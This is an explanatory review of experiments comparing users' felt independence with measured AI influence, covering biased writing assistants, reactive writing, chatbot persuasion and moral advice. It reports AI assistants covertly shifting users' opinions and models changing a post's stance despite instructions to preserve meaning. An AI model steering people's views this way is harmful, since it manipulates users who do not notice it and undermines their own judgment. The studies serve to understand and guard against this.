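# Self-reported autonomy versus behavioral evidence of AI influence

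## What is being compared when a feeling of independence is set against measured influence?

Many people now draft posts, essays and letters with AI systems that suggest text, and ask the same systems for advice. To study how this affects people's opinions, researchers either ask users whether the AI influenced them or run experiments that randomly assign the position the AI argues for.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 people in the United States write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Most of them wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set to favor one side without telling them. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favored social media said that it is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote without an assistant. A writer in the first group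 might accept a few suggestions, write the rest herself, and say afterwards that the view is her own. Her statement and the group's figures both bear on whether the assistant influenced her, and they do not obviously conflict.

### Felt volition and causal independence

When the writer calls the view her own, she may mean that nobody pushed her, that she found the arguments convincing and that she stands behind the result. This is felt volition, the experience of acting willingly and by one's own choice. She may instead mean that she would have reached the same view anyway. This is a claim about causal independence, the degree to which a person's conclusion would have been the same if the AI had said something else or nothing.

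Felt volition is the older idea in psychology and is central to self-determination theory, Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's account of human motivation. In *Facilitating Optimal Motivation and Psychological Well-Being Across Life's Domains*, Deci and Ryan (2008) define autonomy as acting with a sense of choice and warn that it "is not the same thing as independence", by which they mean functioning without relying on others. They would class someone who insists on managing alone because he thinks he has to look competent as controlled, and someone who gladly relies on other people as autonomous. In everyday speech, people tend to treat autonomy and independence as the same thing, as *Grassroots Autonomy*, a study of how laypeople understand autonomy, notes.

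Independence in Deci and Ryan's sense differs from causal independence. A person can rely on an assistant for every sentence of a letter and end up with the same position she would have defended in her own words. Another person can read one suggestion, reject it, and find her view changing anyway.

Felt volition and causal independence can differ. In a hypothetical case, a resident has no settled opinion on whether her town should close its main street to cars. She asks an assistant, which happens to give three arguments in favor. She thinks they are good and votes for the closure without feeling pressured. Had the assistant started with the worries of shopkeepers and disabled drivers, she would have voted against it just as willingly. Her felt volition is high, but her causal independence is close to zero.

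An employee's firm might make him draft a comment on the same proposal in a tool that keeps interrupting him with rewrites. He feels hounded, dismisses them all and submits the opinion he started with. Or he might ignore the tool only because colleagues would think less of him for using it, which is close to Deci and Ryan's example of a person who acts alone under pressure. In both cases the AI has not changed his conclusion, yet he would not say that he felt free.

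### The judgment nobody observes

A person's counterfactual judgment is the one they would have made without the AI, or with an AI that argued the other way. For the resident, it is the vote she would have cast after hearing other arguments. That vote could be stated above only because she is invented, since a real person's counterfactual judgment can never be observed.

In *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), the statistician Paul Holland named this difficulty the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In his notation, a person *u* has two potential responses: $Y_t(u)$, her opinion if she receives the treatment (here, writing with the assistant), and $Y_c(u)$, her opinion under the control condition (writing alone). The effect of the assistant on her is the difference $Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$. She can do only one of the two on a given occasion, so one of the responses never occurs and nobody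 can observe the difference.

According to Holland, asking her opinion before and after gets around this problem only if her opinion would have stayed the same without the assistant and the first question doesn't affect her later answer. For a light switch, these assumptions are so plausible that people rarely notice making them. They are less plausible for an opinion about social media after several minutes of writing about it, since writing alone can change a person's mind. Jakesch and colleagues chose not to ask for opinions beforehand because people who have stated a view may feel committed to it. They asked afterwards what participants had believed at the start, and found that the assistant had shifted these recollections as well.

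Researchers can estimate an average over many people. Suppose four writers would answer as follows on a five-point scale, where 5 means that social media is very good for society.

| Writer | Answer after writing with a favorable assistant | Answer after writing alone | Effect of the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| D | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.0 | +0.5 |

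A researcher sees only one of the two answers in each row. If she randomly gives the assistant to A and D, she sees 4 and 3 among the assisted writers and 2 and 3 among the others, so her estimate is 3.5 − 2.5 = 1.0, twice the true average. If she gives it to A and B, her estimate is 3.0 − 3.5 = −0.5, which has the wrong sign. The six possible ways to pick two of the four writers give estimates that average exactly 0.5, so random assignment gives the right answer on average, though with four people any single estimate may be far off. With about 500 people in each group, as Jakesch and colleagues had, such errors are much smaller because chance puts similar numbers of enthusiasts and similar numbers of skeptics in each group.

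The people who write without the assistant are the control group. Their average answer stands in for what the assisted writers would have answered, on average, without it. The measured shift is the difference in average opinion or choice between randomly assigned groups that saw different AI output or none. Holland stresses that an effect is always relative to some alternative, and the alternative need not be the absence of AI. Jakesch and colleagues also had a group whose assistant argued that social media is bad for society. Comparing the two assisted groups separates the effect of what the assistant argued from the effect of having an assistant. In an opposed-direction design like this one, the AI argues for a position with some randomly chosen participants and against it with the rest.

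The average in the table also doesn't show how each writer moved. Writer B could truthfully deny any influence, and Writer D moved away from the assistant's position, but the average would still be +0.5 if all four had moved half a point toward it. It is also impossible to tell from the 45% and the 35% whether the woman in the opening case is one of those whose answer changed.

### Putting a size on the shift

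Studies use different scales, so researchers usually convert a shift into an effect size called *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers (a measure of how widely people differ from one another). Jakesch and colleagues had independent judges label the sentences in the posts, counting −1 for a sentence that argued that social media is bad for society, 1 for one that argued that it is good, and 0 for the rest. Posts written with an assistant differed from the control group's posts by about 0.29 on average, in the direction that the assistant favored, and the standard deviation was 0.58. That gives

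*d* = 0.29 / 0.58 = 0.5.

If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.5 means that about 69% of the assisted writers score further toward the assistant's side than the control group's average, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Jakesch and colleagues call this effect large, but it is medium by the usual rule of thumb, from the psychologist Jacob Cohen. Because *d* divides the gap between the groups' averages by the spread of scores, the same gap of 0.29 would give a *d* of 1 if people's posts varied half as much.

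This figure describes what people wrote, and someone can write a sentence for convenience without believing it. The survey answers in the opening case are closer to what people thought, and they shifted less.

### What people report

Reported influence is a person's own estimate of how much the AI affected their answer. Jakesch and colleagues asked the assisted writers whether the assistant had "inspired or changed my thinking and argument". About 34% of those whose view matched the assistant's suggestions said it had, compared with about 20% of the others. Perceived autonomy is how free and self-directed a person says they felt, and researchers usually score it as the average of several agree/disagree items.

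Perceived autonomy and reported influence are easy to mix up, but only reported influence is a claim about cause. It concerns the same quantity as the measured shift, though it comes from one person and the shift is measured across a group. Perceived autonomy concerns an experience. The resident who voted to close the main street could therefore give the top score for feeling free and also say, correctly and without contradicting herself, that the assistant had made up her mind for her.

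*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) makes this separation in an experiment on investment advice. Participants ranked three stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, and then ranked them again. The researchers separately recorded participants' opinions of the AI, whether they recognized its influence, and how far their rankings moved.

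### Why interface designers need the comparison

A judgment-preserving design is an interface feature that designers add to an AI tool with the stated aim of letting users reach their own conclusions while the AI supplies text, advice or arguments. It might be a question in place of an answer, a display of several points of view, or a label that marks the AI's edits as proposals.

When a question has a known answer, a designer can check such a feature without asking users how they felt. She can have the AI give a wrong diagnosis or a wrong sum and count the users who follow it. Moral, political and philosophical questions, such as those about abortion or immigration policy, have no answer key, so nobody can score a user's conclusion as right or wrong. Rahman and colleagues used stock rankings, which pose a milder version of this problem. They call such decisions preference-sensitive, meaning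 that several options are defensible and the choice depends on how a person weighs benefits and risks, and they insist on distinguishing movement toward the AI's recommendation from improvement in the decision.

When a designer cannot score answers, it is easy to ask users how independent they felt, and the result looks like evidence. *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps members of the public read and redraft legislation on AI. One of its five design goals is to support revision "while leaving judgments to the user", but the paper's evaluation table lists this goal as "Not evaluated directly". The paper's evidence on this goal consists of participants' proposed changes to the bills and their remarks, such as one person's that "I felt like I was the one who was making my own thoughts". Gaikwad and colleagues caution that the system's suggested questions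 could still shape which issues people considered.

The same tendency appears in research on other tools. In *JudgmentLens*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) want their reading aid for court judgments to protect what they call epistemic agency, which includes a reader's control over the conclusions she forms. They studied that control through participants' accounts of their experience. In *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), a study of AI tools for creative work, respondents say on a questionnaire whether a tool "preserved my sense of agency". That wording accurately describes a feeling, but a reader could wrongly take it to mean that the tool preserved agency itself.

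Asking users whether they feel independent is reasonable, since those who feel bullied by a tool have a legitimate complaint whether or not it changed their opinions. But preserving users' judgment is at least partly a matter of causal independence, and the cases of the resident and the employee show that people can feel independent without being causally independent, and vice versa.

### Influence is not in itself a harm

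A good interface can change people's opinions, because a good argument should move people. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* and uses it to build a prototype AI that argues against the user's view on subjects such as abortion or war. Mill argues that the opposing view may be correct, that if wrong it may still contain part of the truth, and that even a wholly mistaken view helps people understand what they already believe. Someone whom no argument from an AI could ever move would have perfect causal independence but would be a poor reasoner.

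The size of a shift also doesn't show whether the influence was good or bad. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues imagine a participant who moves from 7 to 4 on an immigration scale after a brief conversation with an AI. The three-point shift would be the same whether he had reconsidered his view or yielded to social influence, fatigue or a speaker who seemed authoritative.

In the opening case, a random draw decided which side's arguments each writer met. A good argument that is new to someone gives her reason to change her view a little, whichever side it supports, so it is possible that no individual writer reasoned badly. Yet the average opinion of about a thousand people came to depend on a draw that had nothing to do with the merits of social media, and most of them did not think the assistant had affected them. Outside an experiment, nobody assigns the side at random, but Jakesch and colleagues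 point out that a language model may favor one side by accident, and that even its developers may not know.

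## What happened when people wrote with an opinionated AI assistant?

Earlier studies had found evidence that a biased text predictor could tilt reviews of films and restaurants. Jakesch and colleagues ran the first experiment on whether such a tool also changes what people think about a public issue. Participants saw a mock Reddit page with a post asking whether social media is good for society, and had to reply in at least five sentences. The researchers picked the topic because it is easy to talk about and few people hold fixed views on it. They randomly assigned 508 people to write with an assistant that favored social media, 491 to write with one that criticized it, and 507 to write alone.

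The assistant worked like autocomplete in an email program. When a writer paused for about a second and a half, a continuation of her text, generated by OpenAI's language model GPT-3, appeared in gray, letter by letter. She could accept it one word at a time with the tab key, ask for a different one, or ignore it.

The researchers steered GPT-3 with instructions hidden from the writers. Before each text, the software inserted a line asking GPT-3 to explain why social media is good for society, or why it is bad. This was too weak in early trials because GPT-3 continues whatever text it receives, so when a writer argued firmly for the other side, its suggestions did too. The researchers therefore added a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, asking for one more sentence in favor of the assigned side. With both instructions in place, independent raters judged that 86%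 of the complete sentences GPT-3 suggested supported that side. The figure fell to 62% when GPT-3 only finished a sentence the writer had begun, so writers kept some control over the suggestions.

### The posts moved more than the opinions

People who wrote alone were mildly critical of social media, arguing that it is bad for society in 38% of their sentences and good in 28%. The odds of arguing that it is good were 2.04 times as high for writers with the favorable assistant, and the odds of arguing that it is bad were 2.0 times as high for writers with the critical assistant. Jakesch and colleagues estimated these ratios with a logistic regression. Because the ratios compare odds, 2.04 probably means a rise from 28% of sentences to about 44%, not to 57%.

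On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without taking anything from the assistant. They wrote about 25% jointly with it, typically by starting a sentence and accepting the rest, and accepted 11.5% whole. About one person in four accepted nothing, and one in ten let the assistant write more than three quarters of the post. These figures make it less likely that the posts merely reflect paid participants accepting suggestions to finish faster.

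Haste seems to account for some of the gap but not all of it. Writers who finished in under 160 seconds differed from the control group by 0.38 on the scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.29 for writers overall. Those who spent four to six minutes still differed by 0.20 (*d* = 0.34). The comparison is rough because people chose how long to write, and those who took longer may have had firmer opinions to begin with.

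The main question in the survey that followed was whether social media is, overall, good for society. The researchers did not ask it straight after the writing task, to reduce demand effects, which arise when participants give the answers they think the researchers want. Of the people who had written with the favorable assistant, 45% said yes, compared with 35% of the control group (*d* = 0.22). The critical assistant moved answers the other way by *d* = 0.19. The assistants therefore influenced the opinions people reported after they had finished writing, but both effects were less than half the size of the effect on the posts (*d* = 0.5).

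The participants were probably not trying to please the researchers. When Jakesch and colleagues asked them what they thought the study was about, only about 14% mentioned an effect of the assistant on people's opinions. Most also failed to notice that the assistant took a side, so politeness is unlikely to explain why they agreed with it.

Jakesch and colleagues call this kind of influence latent persuasion. A language model produces some views more often than others, and the people who write with it move toward those views. Unlike a speech or an advertisement, a writing assistant may influence people without anyone intending it to. It makes some opinions easier to put into words than others, much as a default setting makes one choice easier than another. Users can see a default setting, however, while a model's leaning may be invisible to them.

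The posts leaned toward the assistant's side from the first sentence. Jakesch and colleagues reason that the posts should have shifted gradually if the assistant had persuaded people by argument. This reasoning isn't conclusive, because a good suggestion could have persuaded someone before she finished her first sentence. But it fits what Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded" and instead feels like expressing one's own thoughts with some help.

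### What the writers noticed

Writers were more likely to notice the assistant's slant when they disagreed with it, but they often missed it even then. Only 10% of those who shared the assistant's view said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. More than half of those who disagreed called the suggestions balanced and reasonable, and only 15% thought the assistant lacked knowledge or expertise.

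People who disagreed with the assistant were also less likely than those who agreed to say that it had inspired or changed their argument (about 20% versus 34%). Those who agreed accepted more of its text, so they had more visible help to report, even though they had less room to move toward its view.

However, Jakesch and colleagues could not cleanly separate people who had already agreed with the assistant from those who had disagreed. They had to rely on people's recollections of their prior opinions, which the assistant had shifted by 14% of a standard deviation. Some people whom the assistant persuaded probably remembered having agreed with it all along, and so were counted as already sharing its view. The answers also don't show that any particular writer was wrong about herself.

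In an earlier and much smaller study of film reviews, *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), some participants also failed to notice that their assistant was biased. Participants wrote with a system that leaned toward praise or criticism, and the researchers told them about the bias only afterwards. Reviewers whose opinion of the film matched the system's leaning had not noticed it. One of them, on hearing of the bias, remarked that "there was nothing negative about the movie" in the suggestions. Another had seen that most suggestions were negative, but concluded that the system "knew [the movie] was bad". Reviewers whose opinions matched the leaning less closely did notice it. One reviewer also acknowledged being influenced, saying that the negative suggestions had been convincing and that the review would otherwise "have been more positive".

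### Two later experiments

The 2023 experiment covered only one topic, although AIhub reports that the team saw a shift again when it repeated the experiment with another topic. It also did not record what participants had believed beforehand. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues addressed both problems in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026), which reports two experiments with 2,582 people. They preregistered both experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data.

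In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized tests in education. Some wrote alone, and others received suggestions of about 24 words at a time from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favor the tests. A third group wrote without an assistant after reading a fixed list of the AI's arguments. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about tests with unrelated ones to hide the study's purpose.

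People who wrote with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its side than people who wrote alone. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes the scale as running from 1 for no to 5 for yes, with 3 for "not sure". The effect size depends on the standard deviation, which cannot be much more than 2 on such a scale, so *d* must be at least about 0.22, the figure for the favorable assistant in 2023. With a standard deviation of 1.2, which would be unremarkable for a divisive question, *d* would be nearly 0.4.

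The list of arguments shifted people's views less than the assistant did, even though it contained the same information, so that information can't explain the whole shift. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the assistant works partly by leading people to build its viewpoint into their own writing. That is plausible, but the list and the assistant differed in other ways. People read the list once, before they began writing, while the assistant kept suggesting arguments as they wrote, each fitted to the current sentence. The experiment doesn't show which difference made the assistant more persuasive.

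More surprisingly, assisted writers who took none of the AI's words also shifted their attitudes toward its side, as Dolan, Science News and Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* all report. These people made up 30.8% of the assisted writers in the first experiment and 35.3% in the second, according to *Em teste, sugestões de IA em texto influenciam opinião de autores* (2026), a report by the Brazilian news agency Folhapress.

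Nobody randomly assigned people to refuse suggestions, so those who refused may differ from the control group in ways unrelated to the AI. The most likely difference would make the AI's influence look smaller. In the 2023 study, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions, so the refusers should include a larger share of people who disagreed with it. If their answers were still closer to the AI's side than the control group's were, the true shift among them may have been larger than it looks.

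The second experiment, with 1,097 people, avoids much of this because the researchers asked for opinions weeks before the writing task. They could compare each person's answers from before and after using the AI without relying on memory. The long gap also makes it less likely that people felt bound by their earlier answers. The control group's attitudes did not shift, Dolan reports, so writing an essay alone does not seem to have changed the average opinion on these questions. The attitudes of people who wrote with the AI, this time the more advanced GPT-4, moved toward the position it favored.

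Each participant wrote about one of four topics. The AI argued against the death penalty, against voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, for growing genetically modified crops and for fracking, a method of extracting natural gas. Unlike the 2023 study, this one did not have assistants arguing opposite sides of the same topic, so any assistant might have pushed people the same way. The mix of topics makes that unlikely, because an assistant that generally made people more liberal or more inclined to answer yes would not have turned them against voting rights for convicted criminals.

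When asked about the assistant's balance and influence, people answered much as participants had three years earlier. Science News reports that about three quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and Dolan reports that most disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments.

### Warnings did not help

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants before the writing task that the assistant was biased, and told others straight after they had finished. Neither message reduced the shift. They had expected the messages to help, partly because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation. Telling people about the bias should also have helped if they were influenced because they didn't notice it.

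A warning is about the simplest way to preserve users' judgment, and the result suggests that a brief one is not enough. The debriefing's failure is more striking, because writers who ignored a warning at the start may have forgotten it as they wrote, but people who learned of the bias after writing only had to correct their answer to one question, and on average they did not.

It is less clear how firmly the experiment rules out a modest benefit from a warning or debriefing. Suppose the 1,097 participants were split evenly among four groups, who wrote alone, with the AI and no message, with the AI and a warning, or with the AI and a debriefing. Each group would have about 270 people, and with a standard deviation of 1.2, two groups would have to differ by about 0.2 points for the difference to stand out from chance. If a warning removed a third of a half-point shift, the effect could have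 gone undetected, although participants' earlier answers would have made the comparison somewhat more precise. If it removed most of the shift, the effect would have been visible. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team now wonders whether a message works only if it appears in the moment, next to the biased suggestion.

### Feeling in control while the text drifts

An assistant can shift the views of people who refuse its sentences, possibly because they take up its ideas and write them in their own words. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) looked at how this might happen by interviewing 19 people right after a writing session. The topic was again social media, and the software again gave each writer a favorable or a critical assistant at random. On a video call, the researchers replayed the session with every keystroke and suggestion, stopping at the important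 moments to ask what the person had been thinking, so participants did not have to rely on memory alone.

Many participants described losing their train of thought. A suggestion would appear while they were still working out what to say, and they would start reading it. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one said. Instead of asking themselves what they thought about social media, they asked whether they agreed with the suggestion, which was an easy test to pass. Several accepted sentences they would not have written, either because the sentences were well put or because they didn't contradict anything the writer had planned to say.

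They then made the suggested text their own by shortening it, swapping in words they used more often, or adding a story from their own lives, but they usually kept the underlying point. Bhat and colleagues call the whole pattern reactive writing, in which people get their ideas by responding to suggested text instead of searching their own memory first.

Participants felt in charge throughout. One who had started out neutral said, "I didn't feel any pressure as I can always change it." After seeing the replay, the same person said, "I have deviated from my original neutral stance", and was fine with that. Another had planned to focus on the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions about fake news and harassment because "they weren't wrong". A third denied any influence because "in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions".

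All three statements may accurately describe how free the writers felt. The writers could reject any sentence, and some did. But they could not choose which ideas the assistant showed them, and the person who saw ideas about fake news and harassment would presumably have seen different ones with the favorable assistant. Bhat and colleagues compare this with agenda-setting, the finding from news research that the press influences what people think about more than what they think.

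Three of the 19 participants found the assistant intrusive throughout. One of them noticed how positive its suggestions were and decided not to use them, but then wrote to rebut its points. Another participant also took up a topic the assistant had raised in order to argue the opposite, so the assistant influenced what both of them wrote about even though they rejected its opinions.

Nineteen interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, so Bhat and colleagues went back to the logs of the 2023 experiment. They dropped faulty records and outliers, which left 1,291 of the 1,506 sessions, and used language models to sort the text into 20 topics. Addiction and distraction, for example, made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the finished text of the people who wrote with it. Across all topics, people who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 3.97 times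 the odds of writing about it as people who saw none. When the researchers counted only what people had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high.

These ratios probably overstate the assistant's effect. GPT-3 continues what the writer has begun, so someone who sets out to write about bullying will get suggestions about bullying, and the topic will appear in both the suggestions and the essay even if the assistant had no influence. Bhat and colleagues say that their analysis is not strictly causal. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem and also suggests that the assistant had an effect. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, and people with the favorable assistant wrote more about global networks and contact with friends and family.

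The logs also show that assisted writers took about 31% of their text from the AI but finished only about 7.5% sooner than the control group, in roughly 250 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds, during which they weren't typing. If the same software had run during the control group's sessions, its suggestions would have been visible for about 72 seconds. Bhat and colleagues attribute the difference of about 40 seconds to reading and judging the suggestions, time that the control group could spend on its own thoughts.

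They draw some advice for designers from this. An assistant could show suggestions at the cursor only when the writer's direction is already clear, and put anything that might change her topic or stance in a sidebar that she can consult when she wants to. It could also offer several alternatives and show how each would change the text. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the original idea is his. These proposals are sensible, but the researchers had also expected the warning to work, and it didn't.

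### One session with a strongly biased assistant

Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made their assistant strongly one-sided to find out what such a tool could do, and they expect most real products to be less one-sided. Bhat and colleagues also caution that their strongest conclusions apply to assistants that take a side.

However, ordinary language models also favor some positions without being told to. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues asked models from several companies to turn people's texts on contested topics into better social media posts. The models changed the position the posts expressed even when instructed to preserve the meaning, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*. They tended to push toward gun control and feminism, for example, and against the death penalty. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written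 Language* (2026), people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and those who relied heavily on a language model took a neutral position 68.9% more often than those who didn't have one.

Both results are about text, and in the 2023 experiment the shift in text was more than twice as large as the shift in opinion. The Oxford researchers only simulated the effect on public opinion, using data from real social networks. The evidence that co-writing changes what people say they believe still comes from assistants that researchers deliberately biased.

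Jakesch and colleagues also recruited all their participants through Prolific, a paid-research website, and paid them $1.50 for a task that took about six minutes. Six in ten leaned liberal, and 57% had at least a bachelor's degree. Random assignment keeps the comparison between groups fair whoever takes part, but it can't show that the same shift would occur in someone who writes under her own name about something she has cared about for years. The 2026 experiments help a little, since many people have firm opinions about the death penalty, but their participants came from Prolific too.

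These experiments don't show how long the shift lasts, because everyone wrote once and answered the survey soon afterwards. Jakesch and colleagues thought the change was probably transient, and Dolan notes that the 2026 experiments measured only short-term effects. The closest evidence on duration comes from conversations in which a chatbot tries to persuade someone. These differ from co-writing because the person knows she is hearing an argument.

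In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with a language model that tried to persuade them, and between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which followed 2,782 people, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 percentage points right after the conversation to 1.9 points 5 to 10 months later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a study of moral judgments, found no fading after two weeks, but it had only about fifty participants, and the two-week result was barely significant (*p* = 0.043).

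If the effects of co-writing faded at the rates in the two larger studies, a shift of half a point on a five-point scale would fall to about 0.2 points after a month and to less than 0.1 after most of a year. This is a guess, because those studies examined a different kind of influence. It also assumes that people use the assistant only once. Someone whose email program suggests text every day would see the same slant again long before the first shift wore off.

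## Does the same gap appear when people take advice from an AI?

Participants also often misjudged an AI's influence when it gave them advice, in experiments with moral dilemmas, moving dots, garbage bags and pharmaceutical stocks. In one of these experiments, though, the groups whose judgments shifted more also reported more influence. It seems reasonable to expect people to notice when advice changes their minds, because they know they have received a recommendation, whereas people who write with an assistant are focused on the text, which may be one reason they overlook its slant.

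### Moral judgments that people call their own

The clearest mismatch comes from a study of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) repeatedly asked ChatGPT this question two weeks after its release in 2022, starting a new conversation each time. Some answers were in favor of the sacrifice and others were against it. The researchers kept three of each kind and showed each participant in an online experiment one of the six at random.

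Participants then judged one of two versions of the dilemma. In the switch version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the bridge version, someone can stop the trolley only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of the first act and disapprove of the second. Some participants learned that the advice came from ChatGPT, while others read the same text attributed to a "moral advisor".

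The advice changed people's judgments in both dilemmas, whichever source the researchers named, and in the bridge dilemma it reversed the majority view. Krügel and colleagues call the effects of the two sources almost the same, though ChatGPT's effect seems to have been somewhat weaker in the bridge dilemma, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.054). Knowing that the advice came from a chatbot gave people little protection, much like the bias warnings in the co-writing experiments.

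The researchers then asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 80% said yes. From these answers, they inferred the judgment each participant believed she would have made on her own. Participants were randomly assigned to the advice they read, so these inferred judgments should have been about the same across groups if people had managed to discount the advice. Instead, they differed in the direction of the advice in all four combinations of dilemma and source (*p* < 0.01 each). Only participants who read a moral advisor's advice on the bridge dilemma corrected for a detectable part of its influence, though not all of it.

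Only 67% of participants thought that the others would have made the same judgment without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others. Many therefore accepted that ChatGPT's advice could sway other people, but didn't think it had swayed them.

A weakness of this experiment is that it excluded most participants from the analysis. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analyzed only the 767 (41%) who could afterwards identify both the source of the advice and the side it took. They had announced this rule in advance, and it makes sense for studying advice that people understood. But participants answered these questions after making their judgment. Someone who read an argument against the sacrifice, approved of the sacrifice anyway, and later misremembered the advice as favorable would be excluded, while someone who followed the advice would recall it more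 easily. If this happened often, the published results overstate the advice's influence.

The experiment also had no group without advice. This hardly matters for the mismatch, because the groups that received opposing advice can be compared with each other. But it leaves open whether the arguments for the sacrifice, the arguments against it, or both changed people's answers.

Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, tried to address this with a partial replication in Japan. Of 111 people first asked for their judgments without any advice, 50.5% approved of diverting the trolley and 22.5% approved of pushing the stranger. He then gave 1,814 other people advice written by GPT-4 and attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a human expert. Eight students had rated the texts beforehand so that the arguments for each side would be about equally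 persuasive.

The advice shifted judgments in the switch dilemma, as it had in the American experiment, but had no detectable effect in the bridge dilemma (*p* = 0.306). With about 113 people in each group, Ikeda could easily have missed a shift of ten percentage points, but is unlikely to have missed one large enough to reverse a majority of more than three to one, so the two experiments conflict on this point. Ikeda suggests that logical advice may not change judgments that rest on strong negative feelings, and that Japanese participants may be particularly hard to talk out of such feelings. Part of the difference could also arise because Krügel and colleagues excluded some participants, while Ikeda reports no similar exclusions.

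Advice can move people away from a clear majority view, so lopsided initial opinion about the bridge may not be enough to explain why the advice failed there. Ikeda asked other participants to choose between a male surgeon with 20 years of experience and a female surgeon with 30. Only 21.6% of those without advice chose the man, but advice to choose him raised that share, whether it came from ChatGPT or an expert. In a fourth task, participants chose between 90,000 yen now and 100,000 yen in a year. ChatGPT's advice to wait changed their choices, but its advice to take the smaller sum at once did not.

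Ikeda's comparisons with the no-advice group are less reliable than his comparisons between kinds of advice because he did not randomly assign people to that group. Its 111 members took part in a separate survey some weeks earlier, alongside several other questionnaires.

Ikeda asked participants what they would have chosen without the advice, but does not report how many said they would have chosen the same. The replication therefore supports part of the finding that advice moves moral judgments, but does not test the 80% figure. Ikeda used the answers to study who is easily influenced, counting someone as influenced if her actual choice differed from the one she said she would have made alone. People who find decisions difficult and tend to second-guess them were influenced more often. Among participants who had advice from ChatGPT, each extra point on a seven-point scale of this trait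 raised the odds by about 35%. Trust in AI made no detectable difference.

Ikeda concludes that people with little confidence in their own decisions are more susceptible to advice. But his measure counts only the influence that people admit. People who adopt the advice and then say they would have chosen the same anyway, as the American participants seem to have done, count as uninfluenced. Less confident people may be easier to sway, or they may just be readier to admit it, and self-reports alone can't show which.

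### Giving the credit to the better source

Researchers can measure influence more precisely on questions that have an agreed answer, which moral judgments lack. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, had 120 people watch 100 dots move across a screen for one second and estimate what percentage moved from left to right. After 30 estimates alone, each person made 30 more with each of three algorithms, in varying order. One algorithm always gave the correct percentage. A second overstated it by 25 points on average, and a third made errors of about the same size but in random directions.

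On every trial, the participant gave her own estimate, chose how much weight the algorithm's answer should have in a joint answer, and then saw the algorithm's answer. She could not copy it, so any change in her own estimates had to come from what she had picked up on earlier trials.

People who worked with the biased algorithm began to overstate the percentage themselves. Their average bias rose from 0.6 points when they worked alone to 2.7. The accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. The noisy algorithm had no detectable effect on either measure. In a follow-up, 50 other people worked only with the biased algorithm. Their bias grew by about a point with each block of trials and averaged 5 points overall.

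At the end of the main experiment, participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much each algorithm had influenced their responses. They rated the accurate algorithm about one point higher than the biased one. But Glickman and Sharot calculated that the biased algorithm had increased participants' bias as much as the accurate one had improved their accuracy.

That equality is less certain than it sounds because it compares an added bias with a removed error. Glickman and Sharot put the two on a common scale in two ways. One divides each change by its starting value, which works poorly for bias because people started with almost none, and dividing by a number near zero gives extreme results. The other scores how much each algorithm's effect on a person stood out from the effects of the other two, which is a poor measure of the effect's absolute size. Neither method found a difference, but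 it isn't clear that they would have detected one.

The wording of the question was also ambiguous. Participants rated the influence on "your responses", but they gave two kinds of response on each trial, their own estimate and the weight that determined the joint answer. Someone who gave the accurate algorithm a lot of weight could truthfully say that it had influenced her responses most, even though the researchers counted only the change in her own estimates.

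Comparing the biased algorithm with the noisy one avoids the first of these problems, because the researchers can measure the shift in people's estimates in the same units for both. The biased algorithm shifted estimates to the right and the noisy one did not. Participants still rated the two as about equally influential (*p* = 0.11), though the data are compatible with a slightly higher rating for the biased one. This is better evidence that people failed to notice the biased algorithm's effect on their estimates.

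If people judge an algorithm's influence by its quality, they will give most of the credit to a source they consider good and overlook one they consider poor. Something similar may have happened in a shopping experiment, where participants thought less of the AI than of other people.

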